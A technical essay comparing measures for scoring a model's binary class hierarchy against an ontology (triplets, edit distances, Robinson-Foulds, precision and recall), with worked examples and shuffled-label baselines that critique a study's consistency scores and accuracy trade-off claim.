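The reference tree's inner nodes are *mammal*, *animal*, *vehicle* and, at the top, *thing*. A model might produce the mistaken tree if it grouped frogs with horses because people photograph both outdoors. The split tree contains no mistake. It has every group in the reference tree plus {cat, dog}, because a binary tree cannot give *mammal* three children. A good measure should therefore score the split tree much better than the mistaken one.

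### Distances between leaves

One can compare the trees by the number of steps between each pair of leaves. Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, write this distance as

d(a, b) = depth(a) + depth(b) − 2 · depth(LCA(a, b)),

where LCA is the lowest common ancestor. In the reference tree, cat has depth 3, frog has depth 2, and their lowest common ancestor, *animal*, has depth 1, so the distance is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. Six leaves form 15 pairs:

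| Pairs | Reference | Mistaken | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cat–horse, dog–horse | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| cat–frog, dog–frog | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| horse–frog | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| cat or dog with a vehicle (4 pairs) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| horse with a vehicle (2 pairs) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| frog with a vehicle (2 pairs) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| car–truck | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation with the reference column is 16.67 / √(23.33 × 19.73) = 0.78 for the mistaken tree and 24 / √(23.33 × 28.40) = 0.93 for the split tree. Each numerator is the sum of the products of the two columns' deviations from their means, and the two factors under each root are the columns' sums of squared deviations.

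A related method replaces the distance with the depth of the pair's lowest common ancestor, which biologists call the cophenetic value. *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf* (Cardona, Mir and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea of comparing trees by these values to a paper Sokal and Rohlf published fifty years earlier. Correlating the cophenetic values gives 0.83 for the mistaken tree and 0.97 for the split one. *Computing generalized cophenetic distances under all Lp norms* measures the size of the differences between the values instead of correlating them.

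Correlations ignore the names of inner nodes and overall scale, so a tree with twice as many steps between every pair of leaves would still score 1. They do penalise the extra splits that a binary tree is forced to make, and the penalty grows with the number of children under a node in the ontology. If an ontology lists ten breeds directly under *dog*, any two breeds are 2 steps apart. A binary tree that adds the breeds one at a time puts some pairs 2 steps apart and others as many as 10.

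One remedy is to measure how far apart two classes are by the height at which clustering merged them, instead of by counting steps. If cat and dog merge at a height of 0.20 and horse joins them at 0.21, the three are almost equally far apart, as they are in the reference tree.

Ontologies have no merge heights, and their steps are not equal either. Yang and Yin describe several corrections based on the idea that a step deep in WordNet, or in a dense part of it, separates more similar concepts than a step near the top. One correction counts each concept along a path as 1 divided by its depth. But when they compared such measures with people's ratings of word similarity, they found that plain step counts could predict the ratings without corrections. That supports plain counting for the reference tree, but not for binary trees, where many steps exist only because of the clustering method.

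### Shared groups of leaves

The Robinson-Foulds distance, which is popular in biology, counts the groups of leaves that appear in only one of the two trees, ignoring single leaves and the group of all leaves. The reference tree has three groups: the three mammals, the four animals and the two vehicles. The mistaken tree has four: {cat, dog}, {frog, horse}, the animals and the vehicles. One group occurs only in the reference tree and two only in the mistaken tree, so the distance is 3. Dividing by the two trees' total of seven groups gives 0.43. The split tree only adds {cat, dog} to the reference groups, so its distance is 1, or 0.14 after division.

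A branch with k children adds at least k − 2 to the distance from any binary tree, because the binary tree needs that many extra groups. Suppose a reference tree for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 400 groups. A binary tree has 998, so even the best one has 598 too many, and its normalised distance is 598/1,398, or 0.43, the same as that of the mistaken tree above.

Counting only contradictions avoids this. Two groups contradict each other if they overlap and neither contains the other. {frog, horse} contradicts *mammal* because it includes a mammal and a non-mammal but leaves out cat and dog. {cat, dog} lies entirely within *mammal*, so it only adds detail. By this count, the mistaken tree has one group that contradicts the reference and the split tree has none.

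The distance also depends on how far a misplaced leaf has moved. The ImageNet trees have an average maximum depth of 51 levels. If a model places a class at the top of such a branch when it belongs at the bottom, about 50 groups differ from the reference by that one class, and all of them count as wrong.

Ordinary Robinson-Foulds distance counts the inner nodes that must be removed and added to turn one tree into the other, and it ignores their names. *A Linear Time Solution to the Labeled Robinson–Foulds Distance Problem* extends it to trees with labelled inner nodes by also counting label replacements. A correct group with the wrong name then increases the distance, which is useful only if the names can be trusted.

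### Triplets

For any three leaves, a tree shows which two belong together, namely the two that have a common ancestor below the third. Six leaves form 20 triplets. The reference tree leaves one of them, {cat, dog, horse}, undecided because all three have the same parent. It decides the other 19:

- In three triplets, two mammals belong together and the frog is the odd one out.
- In twelve, two animals belong together against a vehicle.
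- In four, the two vehicles belong together against an animal.

The mistaken tree differs from the reference tree on two triplets. It groups the frog with the horse when the third leaf is a cat or a dog, while the reference tree groups the two mammals. The mistaken tree scores 17/19, or 0.89, and the split tree scores 19/19. Of the earlier measures, only the count of contradictions also did not penalize the split tree. Forced splits do not lower this score, because splitting a many-way branch affects only triplets that the reference tree leaves unresolved.

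Triplet scores don't depend on names or depth. Their main weakness is that most triplets test only broad distinctions. In the example, 16 of the 19 triplets test whether animals are separated from vehicles, and only three test how the animals are arranged. A model that separates animals from vehicles but arranges the animals badly can therefore score well. Giving a separate score for each level of the reference tree at which the odd one out splits off would solve this. Levels does something similar with its human judgments, scoring broad and fine triplets separately. Those judgments have the same form, so a tree could also be scored against people and an ontology on the same triplets.

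### Tree edit distance

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into another. Zhang, Statman and Shasha (1992), in *On the editing distance between unordered labeled trees*, define three permitted changes: changing a node's label, deleting a node so that its children move up to its parent, and inserting a node between an existing node and some of its children. Each change usually counts as 1.

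If the inner nodes' names don't count, the split tree needs one change, which is to delete the node above cat and dog so that both join horse. The mistaken tree needs three changes, two to delete the nodes above {cat, dog} and {frog, horse} and one to insert a node above cat, dog and horse. These edit distances equal the Robinson-Foulds distances. The two measures differ when a single leaf is far from its proper place, because edit distance allows a leaf to be deleted and reinserted elsewhere. In a binary tree this takes at most four changes, two for the leaf and two for inner nodes, however far the leaf moves.

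Siblings in a class hierarchy have no order, which makes the exact distance hard to compute. When a change can dissolve a group, its members may end up in several groups of the other tree, so an algorithm has to consider which subsets of them go where, and a group of 20 members has more than a million subsets.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this edit-distance problem is NP-complete, even for binary trees with only two different labels. NP-complete problems have no fast general algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The proof uses a known NP-complete problem: given a list of three-element sets, decide whether some of them together contain each element exactly once. Zhang and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into two trees whose edit distance is below a certain threshold exactly when such a selection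 exists. A fast algorithm for edit distance would therefore also solve the selection problem quickly. The trees in the proof repeat their labels many times, but each leaf class occurs only once in a hierarchy, so comparing hierarchies could be easier than the general problem.

Small trees can still be compared exactly. In *An A\*-algorithm for the Unordered Tree Edit Distance with Custom Costs*, Paaßen (2021) computed exact distances between molecules with a search that skips unpromising changes. With one version of the search, a comparison took about 11 milliseconds for molecules with nine nodes on average and 193 milliseconds for those with about 14. An exact comparison may therefore be feasible for a CIFAR-10 tree, which has 19 nodes, but the search time can grow exponentially with size, and an ImageNet tree has 1,999 nodes.

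### What Zhang's constrained distance gives up

Zhang (1996), in *A constrained edit distance between unordered labeled trees*, made the problem tractable by allowing fewer ways to match the nodes of two trees. Separate subtrees of one tree have to go to separate subtrees of the other. When the algorithm compares two nodes, it can then pair off their children, with at most one partner each. This is the same kind of assignment problem as naming the inner nodes, and fast methods for it exist. The running time is

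O(|T₁| · |T₂| · (deg T₁ + deg T₂) · log₂(deg T₁ + deg T₂)),

where |T| is the number of nodes and deg T the largest number of children of any node. In an earlier paper, *A New Editing based Distance between Unordered Labeled Trees*, Zhang notes that the constrained distance is never smaller than the free one, because every matching it allows is also valid without the constraint. Loosening the constraint can bring the difficulty back. *Pattern Matching in Trees and Strings* (2007) describes a "less-constrained" distance that is again NP-complete for unordered trees.

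Undoing a forced split requires dissolving a group among its siblings, and the constraint prevents that edit. Paaßen gives a minimal example that compares a tree in which c and d form a group next to e with a flat tree of the same three leaves. The free distance between them is 1 and the constrained distance is 3. In the six-class example, the split tree groups cat and dog without horse. The reference tree has no such group, so the constrained edits cannot keep all three leaves in place. They must delete the extra node, delete horse and insert horse again.

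The mistaken tree also has a constrained distance of 3. The smallest set of edits is to delete the node above frog and horse, delete horse, and reinsert horse next to cat and dog. The constrained distance therefore gives the same score to a tree with a mistake and a tree without one.

Wide branches make this worse. Any three leaves in a binary tree include two that join before the third, while a flat branch joins all its leaves at once. So under the constraint, at most two of the k leaves in the branch can keep their places. We must delete k − 2 inner nodes and k − 2 leaves, then reinsert those leaves. This takes 3(k − 2) edits, compared with k − 2 for the free distance.

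On Paaßen's chemical data, predictions based on the faster distances were about as accurate as those based on the exact distance. This is somewhat reassuring about the method in general, but the comparisons were between molecules, where neither tree is binary by construction.

### The closest valid tree

Schwalbe and colleagues use the constrained distance to measure how far a model's whole tree is from an ontology. An ontology is not itself a suitable tree for comparison, because it contains thousands of irrelevant classes and some classes have several parents. They therefore define the closest valid tree as

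T_valid = arg min d(T, T′), over all trees T′ contained in the ontology,

where T is the model's tree and d is a tree distance. Presumably T′ has to include all the leaf classes, though the definition doesn't require it.

The advantage of this search over reducing the ontology to a tree in advance is that the closest valid tree can place *golf cart* under either *vehicle* or *golf equipment*, whichever better fits the model. However, the search is much larger. If 30 classes each have two parents, there are more than a billion ways to choose one parent for each. Schwalbe and colleagues say the resulting measure takes a lot of computation to obtain, and they use it much less than their consistency score.

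The study divides the distance by the cost of deleting every node of one tree and inserting every node of the other, which scales it to between 0 and 1. In the six-class example, the mistaken tree has 11 nodes and the reference tree 10, so the normalised distance is 3/21, or 0.14. The study counts deletions, insertions and renamings of leaves, using the Python package edist. According to the package's documentation, *Unordered Tree Edit Distance*, the function implements Zhang's constrained version.

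If two trees have the same leaves, an unconstrained edit can keep the root and all the leaves, delete the other inner nodes of one tree and insert those of the other. For two binary trees with n leaves, this takes 2(n − 2) changes, just under half of the 4n − 2 needed to delete one tree entirely and insert the other. The normalised unconstrained distance between such trees therefore never exceeds 0.5. The constrained distance can exceed 0.5, but a value of 0.5 still indicates much poorer agreement than the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

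Schwalbe and colleagues provide a random baseline for this reason. They generated binary trees with the same leaves in random positions, with 200 runs for each of several numbers of leaves. The average distance was about 0.35 for very few leaves and about 0.5 for 100 to 1,000 leaves (0.54 for 1,000). They use the baseline to judge how much the trees from a model's text and image encoders differ, which is fair because both trees are binary.

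It is less suitable for comparisons with an ontology, whose nodes can have many more children. Suppose an ontology listed all 200 birds in the CUB dataset directly under *bird*. Every binary tree would then have a normalised constrained distance of 3 × 198 / 600, or 0.99, however it arranged the birds. Every model would look far worse than random against the baseline for binary trees, although none could contradict the ontology.

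The same problem affects the study's attempt to correct models. After the researchers trained embeddings of CIFAR-10 to match the closest trees in SUMO, the average normalised distance from the targets was still between 0.39 and 0.41 for all four models. Two random binary trees with very few leaves are only about 0.35 apart. The correction may have failed, or most of the remaining distance may come from branches in SUMO that no binary tree can reproduce. Computing the distance from the best possible binary tree to each target would show which explanation is right.

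In another test, the researchers swapped two leaf classes in a CIFAR-10 tree and trained the embeddings to match the altered tree. Both trees are binary, so forced splits cannot affect the result. Two renamings undo a swap, so the original tree was at most 2/38, or 0.053, from its target. After training, the average distances for the four models were between 0.072 and 0.102, so the trees had moved away from their targets.

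The study's other measure gives the opposite result. It puts the path distances between all classes in a matrix, subtracts the target's matrix, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. By this measure, the same training brought the trees 15% to 41% closer to their targets.

### Taxonomic precision and recall

These comparisons don't require names for the inner nodes, but researchers who build ontologies automatically from text usually want to check the names too, and they often use precision and recall from information retrieval. Maedche and Staab proposed such a comparison in 2002, and Dellschaft and Staab refined it in 2006. For each class in both hierarchies, one collects the classes above and below it in each hierarchy, keeping only those that both hierarchies contain. Precision is the share of the learned hierarchy's collection that is also in the reference's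 collection, and recall is the share of the reference's collection that is also in the learned hierarchy's. One then averages both over the shared classes.

Suppose the naming step correctly labels three of the mistaken tree's inner nodes *thing*, *animal* and *vehicle*, and labels the group of cat and dog *pet* and the group of frog and horse *mammal*. The two trees then share ten classes. The learned tree puts frog under *mammal*, *animal* and *thing*, and two of these are also above frog in the reference, so the precision for frog is 2/3. Precision is 3/4 for *mammal* and 1 for the other eight classes, so the average precision is (8 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 10 = 0.94. Recall is 2/3 for cat and for dog, because the learned tree doesn't put them under *mammal*. It is 3/5 for *mammal* and 1 for the other seven classes, so the average recall is 0.89.

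If the naming step instead calls the group of cat and dog *mammal* and gives the group of frog and horse a name that is not in the reference, precision rises to 1 and recall to 0.95, although the tree has not changed. The measure drops the parent that frog and horse share because its name is not in the reference. In the split tree, *pet* is dropped for the same reason, and both scores are 1 if the other names are right. Forced splits therefore do not lower the scores as long as the extra nodes have names from outside the reference. If a model's tree shared no inner names with the reference, the measure would have no classes above the leaves to compare.

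A simpler version calculates precision and recall for the links themselves. *Large-scale Taxonomy Induction Using Entity and Word Embeddings* (Ristoski, Faralli and colleagues, 2017) used it to test a method for learning is-a links from embeddings of 4.7 million items in DBpedia, a knowledge graph made from Wikipedia. The method represents each class by the average of its members and by a radius, their typical distance from that average. One class can go below another if its radius is smaller and its average lies within the other's radius. Using the radii gives each link a direction, which distances between averages alone cannot do.

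Ristoski and colleagues' method had a precision of 59.4% and a recall of 46.5% against DBpedia's own hierarchy of 415 classes. Many of its errors put a class under one of its siblings, such as *bird* under *mammal*. Others were debatable, such as *senator* under *office holder*, a reasonable link that DBpedia's editors had not included. The researchers therefore call their precision a pessimistic estimate. Any score that treats a link missing from the ontology as false is pessimistic for the same reason.

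### The same trees under every measure

Putting the results side by side shows which measures can distinguish a mistake from a forced split.

| Measure | Mistaken tree | Split tree | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of path distances | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Correlation of cophenetic values | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Robinson-Foulds distance | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Triplets | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Free edit distance | 3 | 1 | 0 |
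| Constrained edit distance | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Taxonomic precision and recall, first set of names | 0.94 and 0.89 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1 |

Triplets seem the best choice for comparing a binary tree with an ontology. They don't penalise the splits that a binary tree is forced to make, don't need names for the inner nodes, and are easy to compute. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form about 166 million triplets, which can be checked in full or sampled. Constrained edit distance is the least suitable, although it works well enough between two binary trees.

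Triplets also make it clear when a reference cannot be used to test a learned tree. In the invented case of 200 birds in one flat branch, the ontology does not determine the grouping within any of the 1.3 million triplets. Yet the constrained edit distance is 0.99, which looks like almost complete disagreement, and the hierarchical consistency score would be a perfect 1 if edges whose two ends have the same grounding count as correct. Such a flat branch could explain the perfect scores against OpenCyc on CUB.

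### Errors in mapping and naming

All these measures take for granted that each leaf class corresponds to the right node in the ontology. ImageNet's classes are WordNet entries, so their meaning is clear, but the labels in CIFAR-10 are plain words and someone has to choose a sense for each. WordNet has one entry for the animal *horse* and another for the padded apparatus that gymnasts use. If the mapping picked the apparatus, the reference tree would place *horse* with the car and the truck:

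((cat, dog), frog), ((car, truck), horse)

This tree resolves all 20 triplets, and the split tree now agrees with it on only 12, so one wrong sense among six classes has lowered a faultless tree's score from 1 to 0.6. The error would lower the scores of most good models in the same way, so it distorts the overall level of agreement more than the ranking. But it would also raise the score of any model that put horses near vehicles for some other reason.

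The mappings between WordNet and the other ontologies can also contain errors. Schwalbe and colleagues use existing mappings and do not report how often these are wrong. A person could check the mappings for all ten CIFAR-10 classes in a few minutes. ImageNet would take longer, but each ontology needs checking only once, and the results would apply to every model.

When several leaf classes map to the same ontology node, their path distance is 0, and triplets made up only of such classes are undecided. Edit distance needs an extra rule because the reference tree has fewer leaves than the model's tree. One can either copy the shared node for each class, which creates a flat branch, or count the missing leaves as deletions, which penalises the model for a gap in the ontology.

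A leaf class can also map to a node above another leaf class, for instance if one label maps to *boat* and another to a specific kind of boat. Cardona and colleagues point out that cophenetic values for pairs of classes are not enough to identify a tree with such nested classes, so they also compare the depth of each class. A clustered tree always puts both classes at the bottom, so it cannot reproduce the nesting, however well the model represents boats.

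Names also cause errors. In the example, one-to-one matching needs five different names, but the reference tree has only four inner nodes, so at least one name has to come from outside the reference.

The list of candidate names also matters. Schwalbe and colleagues include adjectives, so some nodes get names such as "avifaunal" that do not refer to a class of things. A name like *indoor*, which Keser and colleagues allowed in their pilot, can describe a group accurately and still count as an error in a comparison of is-a relations. Measures that use inner names should therefore come with a second score that ignores them, so readers can tell a bad name from a bad group.

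## What score a random hierarchy would get

Interpreting a score of 0.88 requires knowing what a tree with randomly placed classes would score. Schwalbe and colleagues provide a random baseline for edit distance but not for the hierarchical consistency score, on which their 13 models average between 0.77 and 0.89. Random trees score far above 0 on this scale of 0 to 1, so those averages are less impressive than they look.

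### Why edges almost never score 0

An edge scores 0 only if the ontology has no downward path from the parent's grounding to the child's. If a parent node covers cat, dog and car, and its child covers cat and dog, any class that contains the parent's three leaf classes also contains the child's two. In a tree-shaped ontology, the lowest common ancestor of the parent's leaf classes is then either the same as that of the child's or above it, so a path always exists. This is true even of absurd groups. The lowest common ancestor of cat and truck is something as general as *entity*, which has paths to everything.

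Rare exceptions can occur when classes have several parents. Suppose an ontology puts both *dog* and *house cat* under *carnivore* and under *domestic animal*, and neither of these is above the other. The two animals have two lowest common ancestors, and the software has to pick one. If it picks *domestic animal*, and the next node up adds a wolf, that node's grounding is *carnivore*. No path leads down from *carnivore* to *domestic animal*, so the edge scores 0. This happens because of how the software breaks ties, and the tree itself may be fine.

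A bad tree loses points mainly because its edges skip too many levels, and the number of points it loses depends on how many levels the ontology has.

### Four classes in the right and the wrong pairs

An invented ontology shows the effect. It has two branches, each four steps long:

- entity, organism, animal, carnivore, then cat or dog
- entity, artifact, vehicle, motor vehicle, then car or truck

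The right tree pairs cat with dog and car with truck, while the wrong tree pairs cat with car and dog with truck. The scores below come from applying the 2026 study's formula by hand, not from the study itself.

In the right tree, the two edges below the root run from *entity* to *carnivore* and from *entity* to *motor vehicle*. Each covers three steps and scores 1/(0.5 × 3) = 0.667. The four edges to the leaves cover one step each and score 1. The average is (2 × 0.667 + 4 × 1) / 6 = 0.889.

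In the wrong tree, the root and both pairs have *entity* as their grounding, so the two upper edges start and end at the same node. If such edges count as 1, only the four edges to the leaves lose points. Each covers four steps and scores 0.5, so the average is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.667.

There are three ways to divide four classes into two pairs. The right one scores 0.889, and the two wrong ones score 0.667 each. A random pairing therefore scores (0.889 + 2 × 0.667) / 3 = 0.741 on average, only 0.15 below the right tree.

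The next table changes the number of levels between *entity* and the two groups and leaves everything else as it was.

| Steps from root to leaf | Right tree | Wrong tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

With two steps, the wrong tree gets a perfect score because the formula doesn't penalize an edge for skipping one level. With eight steps, the right tree scores lower than the wrong tree does with three steps.

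### Edges that start and end at the same node

The paper does not define a score for edges whose two ends have the same grounding. Counting such edges as 0 would lower the wrong tree's score from 0.667 to 0.333 with four steps, and from 1 to 0.667 with two. The right tree has no such edges, so its scores would stay the same.

That would separate the two trees better, but it would also penalise the splits a binary tree is forced to make. In the six-class example, the mistaken tree and the split tree both get a consistency score of 0.9 if same-node edges count as 0. Both score 1 if those edges count as 1, so neither rule distinguishes the mistake from the forced split.

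When same-node edges count as 1, no binary tree of those six classes can score below 0.9. Only an edge from *thing* to cat, dog or horse covers more than two steps. At most three of the ten edges can do this, and each loses a third of a point.

The perfect scores against OpenCyc on the bird dataset CUB suggest that the software does not count same-node edges as 0. A tree of 200 birds has 198 edges between inner nodes. If same-node edges counted as 0, OpenCyc would need, for these perfect scores, classes fine enough to distinguish every group from the larger group around it in the trees of 13 different models. The software could leave such edges out of the average, which would give the wrong four-class tree a score of 0.5. The calculations below instead count them as 1, as the formula's cap suggests.

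### Grounding by name instead of by leaves

The paper gives an edge from *canine* to *equine* as an example that scores 0. Such an edge cannot occur under the paper's definition of grounding. If the lowest common ancestor of a node's leaf classes is *canine*, all those classes are canines, so no child of that node can be a group of horses. The example makes sense only if each inner node's grounding is the name that the matching step gave it.

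Grounding by name would penalize mistakes more. Suppose the matching step calls the two groups *carnivore* and *motor vehicle* in both trees. The right tree still scores 0.889. In the wrong tree, *carnivore* is above cat and car, and *motor vehicle* is above dog and truck, so the edges to car and dog score 0 and the tree's score falls to 0.556. In a large random tree, most pairs of names would have no path between them, so the chance level would be much lower. But a good tree would also lose points for every poor name.

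The bird results are consistent with grounding nodes by their leaves rather than by their names. One-to-one matching gives each of the 199 inner nodes of a CUB tree a different name. A perfect score by name would require every name to be a class in OpenCyc and to lie below the name of its parent node. This is hardly possible, because some of the candidate names are adjectives.

### The chance level for a large tree

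A rough chance level for larger trees follows from the same reasoning. A binary tree with n leaves has n − 2 edges that lead to inner nodes and n that lead to leaves. Suppose the random placement mixes the classes so thoroughly that every inner node's grounding is the top of the ontology. The edges to inner nodes then score 1. If each leaf class is D steps below the top, and D is at least 2, the edges to leaves score 2/D. The average is

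S = (n − 2 + 2n/D) / (2n − 2),

which approaches 1/2 + 1/D as n grows. With D = 4.5, the average leaf depth in the three ontologies, the formula gives 0.69 for ten classes and 0.72 for 100 or 1,000.

The study's average scores against YAGO 3 are close to these values:

| Dataset | Trees from images | From both | From text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.757 |
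| ImageNet | 0.775 | 0.797 | 0.795 |

The published scores alone do not show whether the CIFAR-10 trees are better than random, because the estimate of the chance level has two errors that work in opposite directions. First, random trees are not completely mixed. Some small groups near the leaves will contain two animals or two vehicles by luck, which raises the score, as it did in the four-class example. Second, 4.5 is an average over three ontologies, and YAGO 3 may well be deeper, since it takes many of its links from WordNet, where even the shorter of the two paths for *dog* has eight steps. With D = 8, the chance level for ten classes would be only 0.58, and a score of 0.71 would be clearly better than chance.

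For CIFAR-10, the study reports a spread across the 13 models for almost every average, but none for the trees built from images and scored against YAGO 3. Apparently all 13 models got the same score, 0.707672. Their trees cannot all have been the same, because their scores against SUMO and OpenCyc vary. For these trees, then, the YAGO score does not distinguish one model's arrangement from another's.

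### The ceiling on the bird classes

The opposite problem occurs with CUB. If every leaf class lies within two steps of the classes' lowest common ancestor, no edge can cover more than two steps, and every possible tree scores 1. This can happen even when the ontology has a layer of families between *bird* and the leaf classes, so a tree that ignores the families completely would still get a perfect score.

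The results on SUMO and OpenCyc look like this.

| CUB trees built from | Zero-shot accuracy | SUMO | OpenCyc | YAGO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 75.4% | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.871 |
| Both | 68.5% | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| Text | 4.4% | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.824 |

Text embeddings assign only 4.4% of the pictures to the right species, compared with 0.5% for guessing, yet their trees score 0.98 on both SUMO and OpenCyc. These trees may still be orderly, because the names of related birds often share a word, such as "albatross", which could bring their text embeddings together even if the embeddings match few pictures. But all six averages on SUMO and OpenCyc lie between 0.97 and 1, whatever the source of the embeddings, so these scores barely distinguish a good arrangement from a bad one. YAGO 3 separates the three kinds of tree more clearly.

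On SUMO and OpenCyc, the ceiling also raises every model's overall average and shrinks the differences between models. CUB, one of the four datasets, makes up a quarter of that average, and its score is nearly the same for every model.

### Shuffling the leaf labels

One can measure the chance level directly by shuffling the class names among the leaves of the model's tree, without changing the tree's shape, and computing the score again. Repeating this several hundred times shows what scores a tree of that shape gets against that ontology when its classes are placed at random.

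Researchers who compare the internal representations of neural networks have developed this approach in detail. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". They examined the claim that networks become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and the other text. Some popular measures give two unrelated networks a positive similarity, which rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples n. Larger networks tend to have more dimensions, so they can look more alike simply because of their size. After correction by shuffling, the convergence on these measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. The chance level for neighbour agreement is low, at k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among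 1,000 items.

With K shuffles, Gröger and colleagues compute the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

They also put the real score and the shuffled ones in order and take a threshold τ near the top, usually the value that cuts off the highest 5%. A real score at or below τ becomes 0, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect score remains 1:

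S′ = (S − τ) / (1 − τ).

For example, a hypothetical model with S = 0.80 and τ = 0.74 gets 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. The consistency score also needs a correction for its maximum, because even the right tree may score below 1. If the best possible tree scores 0.89, as in the four-class example, the denominator becomes 0.89 − 0.74 and the result is 0.40.

The p-value also shows when a dataset can't be used to test a tree. If every arrangement of the birds scores 1, every shuffled score equals the real one, so p is 1. Four classes are too few because a third of all shuffles of the balanced tree reproduce the right pairs, which gives even a perfect tree a p-value of about 1/3. Ten classes are enough, since there are 3.6 million ways to arrange them.

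Keeping the shape of the tree matters because the chance level depends on it. With the four-step ontology, random labels give an average of 0.741 on the balanced tree but 0.704 on a tree that adds the classes one at a time. The very deep ImageNet trees contain many long branches that add classes one at a time. Models whose trees differ in shape can therefore have slightly different chance levels, even on the same classes and ontology.

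For the same reason, one should shuffle the labels rather than the individual distances between classes. Shuffling the distances separately could put cat very close to both dog and horse while dog and horse were far apart, a pattern that real embeddings seldom produce. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which compares tables of similarities between neurons, avoids shuffling single entries because this destroys the structure of the table and produces "an implausibly easy null". *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026), which tests whether a single tree summarizes many decision trees well, also moves whole rows and columns together.

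If researchers choose the best of several results, they must do the same for each shuffled tree. Gröger and colleagues found that taking the highest similarity over all pairs of layers makes deep networks look more alike, because they have more pairs. Their correction repeats the whole search for every shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this with 500 shuffles for each pair of models. A developer who tries 20 prompts and reports the most consistent tree would likewise have to take the best of 20 for each shuffle. The search for the closest valid tree also picks the best of many, so a fair baseline would run the same search on each random tree.

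Beating a full shuffle is not very hard, since a model can do it by separating animals from vehicles. A stricter test keeps more of the structure in the shuffled data. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models for brain recordings, shifts one whole time series against the other instead of shuffling stretches of time one by one, and reports how far the real score exceeds the shifted ones. For a class hierarchy, one could shuffle the labels only within broad groups. With CIFAR-10, the six animals would be shuffled among themselves and the four vehicles among themselves, which gives 720 × 24 = 17,280 arrangements. A model that beat these would have arranged the animals or the vehicles better than chance, which the full shuffle cannot show.

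At the running times Schwalbe and colleagues report, scoring 500 shuffles against SUMO would take about eight minutes for a CIFAR-10 tree and just under three hours for an ImageNet tree. Scoring the ImageNet shuffles against YAGO 3 would take about 42 hours, but the shuffles are independent and can run in parallel.

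## Whether agreement with an ontology goes with accuracy

Developers usually choose a model by its accuracy, so a separate check of the hierarchy would add little if accurate models also arranged their classes the way ontologies do. Schwalbe and colleagues report "a persistent trade-off between zero-shot accuracy and ontological plausibility", but their published figures do not show this trade-off between models. The negative correlations behind the claim seem to come mostly from differences between the datasets.

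### The correlation across 156 runs

Each of the study's 156 runs combines a model, a dataset and a kind of class embedding (from images, text or both). Each run is measured by its zero-shot accuracy and its hierarchical consistency score against each ontology. Over all runs, higher accuracy tends to go with lower scores, with correlations of −0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for YAGO 3. These correlations are statistically significant but modest, and accuracy accounts for about 21%, 5% and 9% of the variation in the respective scores.

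Pooling the runs is a problem because the datasets differ in both accuracy and score for reasons unrelated to any particular model. Ten everyday classes are easier to tell apart than 200 kinds of bird, and the bird trees get high scores partly because the score has a ceiling there. The table gives averages over all models and all three kinds of embedding.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Score against YAGO 3 |
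|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | 68% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 0.74 |
| CUB | 49% | 0.87 |

The two columns correlate at −0.88. With only four datasets this may be chance, but it is enough to make the pooled correlation negative even if all 13 models are equally good. Averaging the results over all models for each combination of dataset and kind of embedding tests this, because the 12 resulting pairs of numbers contain no differences between models. For YAGO 3 these pairs correlate at −0.35, slightly more strongly than the 156 runs do. SUMO has the same contrast at the extremes, averaging 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CUB.

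The significance tests do not help here because they treat the 156 runs as independent. Testing another 13 models on the same four datasets would lower the p-values without adding evidence about how datasets differ.

### The correlation across models

A fairer comparison uses one average per model. Every model was run on the same 12 combinations of dataset and embedding, so the choice of datasets cannot explain differences between these averages. The last two columns below are Pearson correlations calculated from the study's published model averages.

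| Ontology | 156 runs | 13 model averages | Without SigLIP 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | −0.46 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| OpenCyc | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| YAGO 3 | −0.30 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The negative correlations disappear. Two of them become positive, although much of that is due to SigLIP 384, which is the most accurate model and also has the highest scores on SUMO and YAGO 3. With only thirteen models, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for SUMO runs from −0.24 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be mildly negative, zero or strongly positive. Schwalbe and colleagues note that a model's average accuracy is a weak indicator of its plausibility, but they still conclude from the pooled runs that there is a trade-off.

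The relation may be weak partly because models arrange their classes in much the same way. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) compared the output layers of ten ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and found similar groupings of the classes despite their different designs. If the broad groups hardly vary, accuracy has little to correlate with except small differences in the order of close neighbours. That would also fit the narrow range of the 13 averages.

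### Results for a second score and for combined embeddings

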